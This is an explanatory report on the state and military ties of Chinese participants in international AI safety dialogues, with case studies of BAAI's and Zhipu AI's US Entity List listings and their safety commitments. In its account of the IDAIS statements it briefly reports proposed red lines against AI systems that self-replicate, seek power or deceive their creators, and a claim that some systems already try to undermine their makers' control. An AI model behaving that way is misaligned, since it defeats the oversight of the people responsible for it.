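# State and military ties of Chinese participants in international AI safety dialogues

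## The dialogues, the Chinese participants and the kinds of tie at issue

An AI safety dialogue is a meeting at which experts from several countries discuss severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as a system escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon. Chinese scientists, research institutes and companies attend many of these meetings, and some have signed public warnings with prominent Western researchers. Critics in the United States argue that outsiders should discount what many of the Chinese participants say about AI risk because they have ties to the Party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs) or to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Party's armed forces. These ties range from a professor's state salary to an advisory role to the cabinet to active service as an intelligence officer, and a reason to discount the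 officer's statements may not apply to the professor's.

In *International AI safety dialogues*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) handbook for organisers, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) supported these meetings but expected Chinese participants to have closer government connections on average than their American counterparts. They did not consider this a reason to exclude anyone, but they warned that it could limit what Chinese participants can say and change how others interpret their words. As a precedent, they cited the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms and the Soviet participants were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs.

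### Official, semi-official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* defines Track II as informal and unofficial contact between private citizens. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial but, according to IAPS, include some government officials.

The United States and China have done little on AI at the official level. Their governments held a first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says it stalled because the political and technical members of the two delegations did not match up. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, complained that more than two years had passed without another, although Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start a new one. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026),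 in *AISN #82*, reported that the new dialogue began after Xi's visit to the White House in September.

A track 1.5 meeting took place in Beijing in August 2026. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), a summary of a Chinese state television report, the Chinese participants came from government agencies, local authorities and think tanks, and the American participants included the Asia Society. The agenda covered AI, trade and political trust.

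The longest-running track II channel is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xiao is the deputy director of CISS. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, Yaqi Li's 2026 prize essay for the journal China Focus, counts twelve rounds since October 2019, funded by two private foundations. The two institutions have also published a joint glossary of AI terms in national security, with American and Chinese definitions side by side. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the channel's survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

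Participants in unofficial dialogues can have close ties to government on both sides, and the dialogues would be of little use if participants had no way to reach their own officials. Guest and his co-authors note that a track II participant may have close professional contacts in government, so long as everyone understands that the participant speaks in a personal capacity. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described the American and Chinese experts who met in Thailand in May 2024, days after the Geneva talks, as having close government ties.

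The number of such channels depends on how they are counted. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, wrote in September 2026 that Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise working on AI safety, counts 12 track II dialogues between China and the West. The comparable figure in May 2024, which included track 1.5 dialogues, was eight. Both figures probably refer to series of meetings rather than individual meetings, since the Brookings–Tsinghua channel alone has held a dozen meetings.

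Outsiders learn only part of what happens at these meetings. Guest and colleagues recommend that organisers keep confidential who said what, so that participants can speak freely, and that they consider withholding some names too, though this could reduce credibility. The public has only signed statements, partial lists of names and the biographies of the people listed, so most of the argument about Chinese participants is based on those biographies.

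### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have produced the most prominent of the signed statements. Four scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The others were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which Heide co-founded, runs the series. The Forum started as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI and later became an independent non-profit, as *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced.

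At Oxford the signatories called in general terms for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines against developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice that September they called AI safety a global public good. They asked states for agreements and institutions to prepare for emergencies, asked developers for stronger safety guarantees, and called for more research on verifying safety claims by states and companies.

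The Shanghai round, in July 2025, dealt with deception by AI systems. Its statement says that some systems already show the capability and propensity to undermine their makers' efforts to control them. The signatories wanted mandatory safety evaluations, monitoring before and after release, and red lines. They said an international body could help verify that the red lines were observed. Li lists a fifth session, in London, but gives no date.

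On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm, according to the organisers. After the Shanghai discussions they again met officials and company executives. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the announcement of the Venice statement, Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference in making policy. As a founder of the series, he has an interest in saying so. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, similarly says in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that track II statements in general have "informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". Supporters see this access to officials as the main benefit of the meetings, but critics can cite it as evidence that the Chinese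 scientists belong to the system they claim to advise.

### Who attends from China

More of the well-known participants come from Tsinghua University than from any other institution. They include Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy who signed in Beijing and Venice. Zhang HongJiang, who signed the first three IDAIS statements, was the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute that the US government put on an export blacklist, the Entity List, in March 2025. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* rates BAAI's promotion of international cooperation as probably its largest contribution to AI safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large research institute, and the smaller Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, were partners in the 2025 round. Zeng Yi, who studies AI ethics and brain-inspired computing, is from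 the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy. Peking University has sent researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

Companies appear less often. The signatories of the Beijing statement included the chief executives of Zhipu AI, which develops large language models, and the AI security firm RealAI, as well as the head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Zhipu AI is now also on the Entity List.

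Since February 2025, several of the research bodies have also belonged to a network called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. Its members include two agencies with direct government ties, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development. Its main public voice is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who has also signed IDAIS statements. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* counts her among China's most prominent diplomats.

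### The Party-state in universities, institutes and firms

Almost nobody on that list could work in China without some contact with the Party. In a Chinese public university, the president works under the leadership of the university's Party committee. The Party's constitution requires a branch in any workplace with three or more Party members, including private companies. Guest and colleagues think the Chinese government probably has more political influence over its universities and companies than the American government has over its own. They add that the Chinese government also plays a larger part in developing advanced AI. Their example is BAAI, which receives funding from the central government and the city of Beijing and was among the leading developers of frontier models in 2023. They could think of no real American equivalent.

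Military-civil fusion is a national policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian and military bodies, so that the PLA can draw on the work of universities and commercial firms rather than rely on the state arms industry alone. Under this policy, a large engineering university can have a defence laboratory in one building and a department with no military work in the next, and a company can have the PLA as one of many customers.

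The policy makes it easy to treat an institution's civilian name as proof that it does no military work, or to treat the policy itself as proof that everyone there does. An institutional tie is a link between the army or the state and a person's employer, while a personal tie is a link to that person's own work or post. The two have to be distinguished because evidence of an institutional tie does not by itself establish a personal one.

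### The American and Australian lists

Much of the documentary evidence about institutional ties comes from government lists, above all the Entity List, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), the bureau's press release on 80 additions in March 2025, sets out the procedure. A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, and where appropriate the Treasury, adds entities by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or change its entry, so a single department can keep an entity on the list even if all the others want it removed.

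To list a body, the committee must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the body has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, is involved in them now, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This standard is well short of proof, and a significant risk of future involvement is enough to meet it. A listing can therefore be lawful without any finding that the body has ever worked for the PLA.

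The government publishes little of its reasoning. In its March 2025 release, the bureau gave a sentence or two of reasons for each group of entities. It added 27 Chinese entities to the list for acquiring or trying to acquire American goods in support of military modernisation, and seven for doing the same in support of quantum technology. It added another 12, 11 in China and one in Taiwan, for developing advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for Chinese users "with close ties to the country's military-industrial complex". The military ties in that last reason are the customers', which matters to anyone using such a listing as evidence. A reader cannot tell from the sentence how much any one of the 12 sold, to whom, or whether it knew what the customer did.

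A listed body can ask the committee in writing to remove it or amend its entry, and the unanimity rule then applies. While it is listed, anyone who wants to supply it with goods, software or technology under US export control needs a licence. The listing does not freeze the body's money or forbid Americans to meet its staff, sit on a panel with them or sign a statement with them. But "technology" in export law includes technical know-how, so an American engineer who explained controlled design details to a colleague from a listed institute could need a licence. Published research is not controlled. Organisers also have other reasons to avoid such details. IAPS worries that track II talks on AI could spread dangerous knowledge or reveal a country's capabilities, and Guest and colleagues advise a rule against sharing technical specifics.

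The 1260H list also comes up in disputes over these ties. It is named after the section of the US defence authorisation act for 2021 under which the Defense Department lists companies operating in the United States that it considers Chinese military companies. The list covers commercial businesses, so universities do not normally appear on it. Its main legal effect is on Pentagon purchasing. The definition of a Chinese military company includes military-civil fusion, so a company can qualify by contributing to the defence industry without belonging to the army.

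The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, launched the China Defence Universities Tracker in 2019 to help foreign universities choose their partners. ASPI's researchers rate Chinese universities and institutes by the risk that their links to the military and security agencies present. The ratings have no legal force. Each entry describes the defence laboratories, security clearances and research ties behind the rating, so readers can see more of the grounds for it than they can with the Entity List. A high rating applies to the whole university, including staff in fields such as philosophy.

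### A ladder of ties

The ties that critics cite fall into six kinds, listed here roughly by how closely they connect a person to the army or the security services.

1. Party membership or state funding. Nearly every senior Chinese academic has at least the second, so it does little to distinguish one participant from another.
2. A government advisory post. This is a personal tie, though usually a civilian one. AI Frontiers calls Xue Lan a key adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs what appears to be a national standards group on AI safety, and according to *AI Safety in China #26* one of his vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.
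3. An employer that does military research. The tie is institutional, and its weight depends on how near the participant's own department is to the research in question.
4. An employer on the Entity List or a similar list. This is also institutional, and it adds the judgement of a foreign government to whatever facts lie behind it.
5. Own work for the army, such as a research grant from the PLA, a weapons project or papers written with military co-authors.
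6. A post as a serving officer or as an employee of an intelligence service. Such a person takes orders from the institution whose intentions are in question.

This ranking is rough. An adviser who depends on the goodwill of ministers may have more to lose by contradicting them than a programmer at a listed company, although the programmer ranks higher. A formal post also does not show how much influence its holder has, or whether the holder influences the state or the state influences the holder. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese bureaucracies that deal with AI, Matt Sheehan warns that outsiders find their internal politics very hard to understand and that parts of his guide are informed speculation.

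### Two separate objections

Critics draw two conclusions from these ties and often fail to separate them. The first is that the Chinese participants are not independent. Li treats this as an everyday difficulty for Western researchers, who have to ask whether a Chinese co-author's position comes from independent analysis or from "state-directed messaging". In the mild version of this worry, which is close to what Guest and colleagues expected, participants believe what they say but avoid certain subjects, such as the PLA's own use of AI. In the severe version, they say what the Party-state has told them to say. Evidence for the mild version is much easier to find, and it gives listeners reason to notice what participants leave out without dismissing their warnings.

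The other conclusion is that the participants' words mislead foreigners about what the Chinese state intends. This complaint is partly about the listeners. Advocates of cooperation do collect Chinese statements as signs of official willingness. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of catastrophic risk from AI, did so in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Its sources include a speech at Davos by the vice premier Ding Xuexiang and remarks by China's ambassador to the UN Security Council. Both speakers are officials, whereas a warning from a computer scientist at an IDAIS meeting is further from policy. Chan (2026) argues in *China is scared of AI* that policy in Beijing rests on other fears. He says Chinese leaders worry more about social instability and political content than about a superhuman system that threatens humanity,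 though he sees limited signs of growing concern about large-scale dangers, including cyberattacks.

The second conclusion does not follow from the first. If the Party-state scripted the scientists completely, their statements would be a fair guide to what it wants foreigners to hear, and perhaps to its policy. Statements by completely independent scientists could be sincere and well founded but reveal nothing about the state's plans. A critic who makes both objections has to explain why the state would arrange warnings it does not mean. Kimmel describes one possible answer, which American sceptics give about official talks. They argue that a government may want to look like a "responsible power", or to stall binding rules, while giving up very little.

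He also asked two groups to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. One was made up of former American officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and the other of people involved in track II work on AI safety. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better-than-even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The track II group was more hopeful on nearly every topic. They may know more about the technical issues and their Chinese colleagues, but they may also have mistaken those colleagues' openness for Beijing's, which is the error that the second objection predicts. Because the poll measured only opinions, it cannot show which group is right.

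## The Beijing Academy of AI: a dialogue host on the US Entity List

BAAI co-hosted the March 2024 IDAIS meeting that proposed red lines for AI development. A year later the US government put BAAI on the Entity List and gave military work as the reason. Two of BAAI's leaders had signed the red lines, so anyone who wants to discount Chinese warnings because of military ties can cite an official finding against the signatories' institute. Public sources cover BAAI's founding and funding fairly well, but the rule that put it on the list has only two sentences about its alleged work for the military.

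### Public founders and public money

In November 2018 China's Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government announced a local AI programme, the Zhiyuan Action Plan, and set up BAAI as its main research body. Its backers included Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies such as Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi, according to *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), a profile by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. The science minister and the mayor of Beijing both attended the launch. *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (Deng, 2018), a Peking University news item, described the institute as "under direction and support" of the city and of Haidian, the district where Beijing's leading universities are.

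Government bodies took the lead in every account, but the accounts differ slightly on the ministry's role. *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018), the state news agency Xinhua's report of the launch, says the ministry and the city guided the plan together. Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI (2019) credits the founding to the city's science and technology commission and Haidian District, with support from the ministry. The Beijing Municipal Government also names the commission and the district.

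They also supply money. DigiChina's profile mentions government funding and government data. Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's 2026 budget, *2026 年度部门预算信息公开*, makes the commission responsible for setting up, managing and serving the city's "new-type R&D institutions", research institutes that Beijing created to try out looser rules than those of ordinary state institutes. The commission plans to spend about 10.3 billion yuan in 2026, nearly 9 per cent more than it budgeted for 2025, partly, it says, to give these institutions more support. The budget does not name BAAI or give its share. But Deng counted BAAI among the city's new research institutions in 2018, and Beijing Municipal Government's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026) counts ten of them, in fields that include AI, and promises their researchers stable, long-term support.

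Much of BAAI's early money went to people who worked elsewhere. Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019) described a scheme to pay 100 scientists a year more than 500,000 yuan each (about $75,000) "to serve the city's AI development". By January 2020 BAAI had announced 65 of these scholars, only four of them from the private sector. Huang Tiejun, the Peking University computer scientist who was BAAI's first dean, said they could work on any topic except those on a "negative list", which BAAI did not publish.

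When BAAI protested against the American listing, it called itself a "non-governmental, non-profit research institution", according to Chen's *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*. The accounts of its founding do not contradict the claim to be a non-profit. "Non-governmental" may accurately describe its legal form, since Chinese law has a category for privately run non-profits, which can be funded largely by public money. But the term is misleading as a description of BAAI's relationship with the state, because government bodies launched it, support it financially and, in Deng's account, direct it.

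State money alone puts BAAI on the lowest rung of the ladder of ties. The American listing is the reason to place it higher.

### BAAI's work on AI safety

In May 2019, BAAI's research centre for AI ethics and safety, led by Zeng Yi, released the Beijing AI Principles, which cover the development, use and governance of AI. DigiChina counted them among the first such guidelines from any organisation with Chinese government backing.

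The academy also brought foreigners to Beijing. About 1,500 people attended its first large conference, in autumn 2019, including more than 100 leading experts from China and abroad. A vice minister of science and a vice mayor of Beijing spoke. Ding was unimpressed by the academy's technical research and suspected that part of its purpose was to convince bureaucrats that it was doing "cool AI things", but he excluded its ethics and safety work from this criticism. The academy's June 2023 conference included a forum on AI safety and alignment. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke by video link, and other Western speakers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

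BAAI was the Safe AI Forum's local partner for the IDAIS meeting on 10 and 11 March 2024. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists Zhang HongJiang and Huang, who had succeeded him as BAAI chairman, among the participants. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, notes that Zhang worked at HP Labs in Silicon Valley before returning to China. Both men appear in the series' own list of signatories, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

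Besides the red lines, the Beijing statement's 24 signatories wanted governments to register AI training runs above a certain size. They also called for methods of measuring whether a system had crossed a line, and for more than a third of AI research and development money to go to safety. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China pointed out that none of this was binding, so the companies whose staff signed had made no concrete commitments. BAAI made none either. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence (IDAIS)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI governance documents, classes the statement as addressed mainly to governments.

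Zhang repeated some of the message to a Chinese audience within weeks. At a roundtable that a Chinese media platform published on 26 March, he said that AI could lead to human extinction and that all future models should undergo safety certification. He proposed spending at least 10 or 15 per cent of AI research and development funding on safety. That is less than half the share he had just signed up to, but Concordia AI believed it was the first time he had publicly called for a minimum level of safety spending.

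Huang's interest in AI risk predates the dialogues. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three Chinese researchers, traces it to a 2015 article in which he argued that machines could match or surpass the human brain and admitted that he did not know whether they would be "angels or devils". In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad, human-like abilities. He also signed the 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause training of models larger than GPT-4 for six months. In 2025 he shifted his emphasis, saying that the right response to a sharp spear was a stronger shield. Logogram finds his technical ideas muddled in places and notes that BAAI has not matched his concern with resources or been a major producer of safety research.

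BAAI has contributed mainly by bringing people together, as IAPS also concluded, and its closeness to government helped it do so. Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* quotes a press report that described the presence of Chinese officials at the March meeting as a sign of "tacit official endorsement". Premier Li Qiang visited BAAI two days after the meeting. According to another issue of AI Safety in China, he talked about AI's importance for economic growth and also went to Baidu that day. His visit is therefore evidence of BAAI's standing with the leadership, but it reveals little about the leadership's view of the red lines.

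### The March 2025 listing

The listing took effect on 25 March 2025. The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), covers twelve bodies in three groups.

| Bodies | Reason the bureau gave | Licence applications |
|---|---|---|
| BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology | Acquiring and trying to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation; developing large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence | Presumption of denial |
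| Six subsidiaries of Inspur, a cloud computing company, one of them in Taiwan | Contributing to Inspur's supercomputers for military use, particularly by obtaining or trying to obtain American items | Policy of denial |
| Henan Dingxin, Nettrix, Suma Technology and Suma-USI | Helping to develop China's largest supercomputers; manufacturing for Sugon, a server maker that has built machines for military users | Policy of denial |

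For BAAI, the licence requirement also covers certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, and the bureau will normally refuse licence applications. Export control law exempts Entity List rules from the usual notice and public comment, so BAAI had no formal chance to contest the charge publicly before the rule took effect.

The Bureau of Industry and Security makes a more serious charge in the rule than in the press release it issued the same day. In the press release, the bureau attributed the military ties to the customers of the twelve bodies, but in the rule it asserts that BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom themselves developed models and chips "for defense purposes". A laboratory that sold a language model to a civilian firm with army contracts would fit the press release's description but might well not fit the rule's. Because the rule is also the legal text,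 its charge is the one to test.

The bureau names both organisations and both kinds of product in one sentence, so it is unclear whether BAAI developed the models and the company the chips, or whether each did both. They have neighbouring units on the third floor of the same building in Haidian, which suggests a close connection, but the bureau does not describe one. According to DigiChina, chips were one of BAAI's four research areas in 2020, so work on them would not be surprising. But civilian institutes also work on chips, and the charge depends on the purpose of the work.

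The bureau published no evidence of that purpose. It named no military customer, contract, model or chip, and it did not identify the American items that BAAI had bought or tried to buy. For the other ten bodies, it pointed to a parent or partner already on the list (Inspur Group since 2023, Sugon since 2019), whose earlier listing decisions a reader can look up, but it cited no such link for BAAI. The committee may have good evidence that it cannot release without exposing its sources, and the rules did not require it to publish any.

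### What would count as independent evidence

Three kinds of public record could support the charge without help from the US government, but the bureau cited none of them. The strongest would be a PLA procurement notice naming BAAI as a supplier, because it would identify both the customer and the product. Research papers written jointly with military institutes would be weaker evidence and would need careful reading, because 94 of the more than 260 people on BAAI's research team in late 2021 were part-time scholars, by the city government's count. A professor who held a BAAI stipend and wrote a paper with a military colleague may have done so for the university that employed him. Records of staff with past or present PLA posts would raise the same question of which employer they were working for.

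Military use of BAAI's published models would show even less. BAAI says it has released about 200 models, which users have downloaded nearly 600 million times. An army laboratory could be one of those users without BAAI knowing, so its use of a model would not establish that BAAI built it for defence.

The city's 2026 budget shows a distant connection between BAAI and the military. It lists promoting military-civil fusion in science and technology among the duties of the science commission that helped found BAAI, in the same paragraph as the commission's responsibility for new-type research institutions. That makes the commission a reasonable place to start looking for a channel between BAAI and the PLA. But the commission oversees science across the whole city and would have this duty even if BAAI had no military ties, so the passage suggests how military work could reach BAAI without being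 evidence that any did.

The academy's institutional tie to the state is well documented. The evidence for its tie to the army is the US government's claim, which anyone who trusts the committee's judgement will give some weight. The bureau made no allegation about the two signatories, Zhang and Huang, personally.

### BAAI's reply

BAAI said it was shocked and demanded that Washington reverse the decision. It called the listing a "wrong decision without any factual basis", according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025), a summary of its official statement. BAAI said its research was available to everyone, AI was a public good, and the listing had seriously damaged open cooperation. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, adds that BAAI cited its active part in international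 dialogues on AI safety. China's foreign and commerce ministries condemned the whole round of listings the next day, according to Global Times' *Ministries criticize US blacklisting of Chinese entities* (2025).

Open publication lets outsiders inspect an institute's models and data, but it does not answer the charge, because an institute that publishes 200 models can still build another under contract. In the statement as Chen and Cheng report it, BAAI did not say whether it had ever had a military customer or tried to buy the American items that the bureau had in mind. Its part in the dialogues answers the charge even less, since a body can host meetings on the dangers of AI and also supply models to the army.

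### The dispute over safety cooperation

Whatever BAAI did, the listing may have harmed others. The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, argued that blacklisting the institute would make it harder for countries to work together against AI's risks. An American laboratory that wanted to test a safety technique with BAAI would probably not get a licence to share controlled software or know-how. Western universities and companies may also avoid legal contact because their lawyers find it simpler to refuse than to check. Within China, scientists who have argued for cooperation on safety must now explain to sceptical colleagues why the institute that hosted the red lines meeting is under sanctions.

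Supporters of the listing can reply that safety work does not offset military work. The Entity List is meant to keep American technology from the Chinese military, and a chip that reaches a weapons programme through BAAI does the same damage whatever BAAI's chairman has signed. If hosting a dialogue protected an institute from export controls, every laboratory hiding military work would have a reason to host one. The allegation of military work is also relevant to the red lines themselves, because two of them concern capabilities an army might want, namely helping to build weapons of mass destruction and carrying out cyberattacks.

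The reply is sound if BAAI did develop models for defence, because its safety record would then be no reason to keep selling to it. But the public cannot check whether it did. The reply also concerns the supply of technology, not whether BAAI's scientists are worth hearing. Several American AI companies have taken defence contracts while their leaders warned of human extinction, and few people conclude from the contracts that the warnings are insincere. An American official could consistently refuse BAAI a shipment of chips and still want Huang to take part in the dialogues.

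The harm to cooperation is likewise uneven. Most of BAAI's contribution to safety has been meetings and joint statements, which remain legal under the listing. Joint technical work faces a real legal barrier, but BAAI was doing relatively little safety research before the listing. Nobody has measured how many invitations Western institutions have quietly withheld or declined because of the listing.

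### Since the listing

The dialogues that BAAI once hosted have continued. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the fifth round took place in London in 2026, and that Fynn Heide, head of the Safe AI Forum, took a delegation to Tsinghua in March of that year. The 2025 round was held in Shanghai and both its Chinese partners were Shanghai institutes, so the choice of partners is not evidence that the organisers dropped BAAI because of the listing.

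BAAI has not changed its ambitions either. Two months after the listing, Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025) summarised an interview in which Huang said the institute existed to do what universities could not and companies were reluctant to do. BAAI also belongs to the CnAISDA network, so a foreign AI safety institute that deals with the network may be dealing with a listed body. The listing has no expiry date, and removing it would take a unanimous vote.

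## Zhipu AI: a company that signed safety commitments and was then sanctioned

The US government added Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai, to the Entity List in January 2025, about ten weeks before it added BAAI. Eight months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu had promised to publish a plan for managing the severe risks of its models. BAAI had made no such commitment. Zhipu's promise had a deadline, so outsiders can check whether the company kept it, even though they cannot determine what the company does for the army.

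### From a Tsinghua research group to the stock exchange

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in Beijing in June 2019 and released the first of its GLM language models in March 2021. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls Zhipu the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. Zhipu sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of $7 billion. By mid-July its market value was about $65 billion, although its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million.

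Zhipu's founders kept control as it took outside investment. DIGITIMES (2025) reported that the company had no single controlling shareholder in spring 2025 and that its effective controllers were Tang Jie, a co-founder, and Liu Debing, the chairman. Tang, who is also a professor at Tsinghua, owned 7.4 per cent of the company directly, and Liu controlled another 17.4 per cent of the votes through a shareholding platform.

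Some of the outside money came from the state. TechNode's *ZhipuAI secures state-run funding as China promotes AI* reported in March 2024 that an AI fund led by the Beijing city government had invested an undisclosed sum. Shen's *Chinese AI unicorn Zhipu adds Beijing, Shenzhen government funds as shareholders* found from company records that the Beijing fund took a 1.49 per cent stake that November, and that a fund controlled by the city of Shenzhen had also become a shareholder. The records price the Beijing stake at 465,090 yuan, or about $65,000. That would value the company at under $5 million, so the figure is probably the fund's share of registered capital, not what it paid.

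A stake of that size gives the city few votes. Zhipu would still have reason to stay on good terms with a government that is both an investor and a customer, but the same is true of many Chinese technology companies.

### Promises in Beijing, Venice and Seoul

Zhang Peng, the chief executive, signed the IDAIS red lines in Beijing in March 2024. *AI Safety in China* described his signature as notable because he had not previously expressed major concern about the risks of the most advanced models. Tang signed the Venice statement that September, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

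On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its models, including misuse, and at what point it would find a severe risk intolerable. If it could not keep the risk below that threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies were to set the thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025, with advice from "trusted actors including home governments as appropriate", which in Zhipu's case means the Chinese government.

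Zhipu did not publish a framework in time. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI developers, found that Zhipu still had none when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Of the seven graded companies that had signed at Seoul, the only other one without a published framework was Mistral, which is French and not under American sanctions.

Zhipu received an overall grade of D- in July 2026, ranking fifth of the nine companies graded. It had received an F a year earlier in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and a D in between. Reviewers found it more transparent than its Chinese competitors, and it was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's questionnaire. The reviewers credited it for some safety research and for preparing to handle incidents, but failed it on risk assessment and governance.

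They also criticised Zhipu, along with Alibaba and DeepSeek, for leaving the most extreme risks to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity". This is more directly relevant to Zhipu's independence than the municipal shareholdings are. If Zhipu waits for officials to decide how to handle extreme risks, its own views may not affect what it builds.

Yet its chief executive has publicly backed stricter limits on AI development than his Western counterparts have. In October 2025 Zhang signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. No one else in the leadership of the nine companies signed. Zhang was still willing to sign such a statement nine months after the Entity List decision.

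The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale AI risks, so it is inclined to grade companies strictly. Its seven-member panel includes Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, who signed IDAIS statements alongside Zhipu's leaders, and it keeps individual grades confidential. Readers can discount the grades for these reasons, but whether Zhipu has published a framework does not depend on the panel's judgment.

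### The January 2025 listing

The rule in the Federal Register (2025) took effect on 16 January 2025. It names ten Zhipu companies: the parent, five others in Beijing, and one each in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. As with BAAI, the government will normally refuse licences to supply them.

The rule gives the same one-sentence reason for all ten companies, which is that they advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It identifies no military customer, contract or product. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the company in Nanjing did any military work or was included because it belongs to the group.

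The charge is also vaguer than the one against BAAI, because it mentions neither products made for defence nor attempts to obtain American goods. It does not specify what the research was integrated into, so a reader cannot tell whether Zhipu's engineers built models into army systems or the army merely adopted public ones. In the same rule, the government was more explicit about how an eleventh company's work would reach the military. It accused Beijing Keyi Hongyuan of helping to develop lithography technology that would let China make advanced chips for military use.

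Zhipu said it "strongly disagrees" with the decision, according to Report.az's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu strongly opposes inclusion* (2025), which relays the South China Morning Post. The same report places the decision among a flurry of trade restrictions in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency. Zhipu also said it had always developed AI to the highest safety standards, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. Like BAAI's appeal to its part in the dialogues, that does not answer the charge. The Future of Life Institute noted in 2026 that Zhipu has continued to deny military ties. Zhipu's forecast that the listing would not have a big impact on its business has held up better than its claim about safety standards, because revenue doubled in the year of the listing.

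If the charge is true, it matters more for Zhang than BAAI's listing does for a part-time scholar there. As chief executive, Zhang is responsible for which customers his company takes on, so the company's tie is close to a personal one for him.

### What OpenAI reported

*Chinese Progress at the Front*, published in OpenAI's policy newsletter in June 2025, reports that Zhipu has received more than $1.4 billion in state-backed investment, has numerous government procurement contracts and plays a part in setting national AI standards. According to OpenAI, Zhipu's leaders often meet Party officials, including Premier Li Qiang. OpenAI did not break down the $1.4 billion, which may include funds where the state is only one of several investors.

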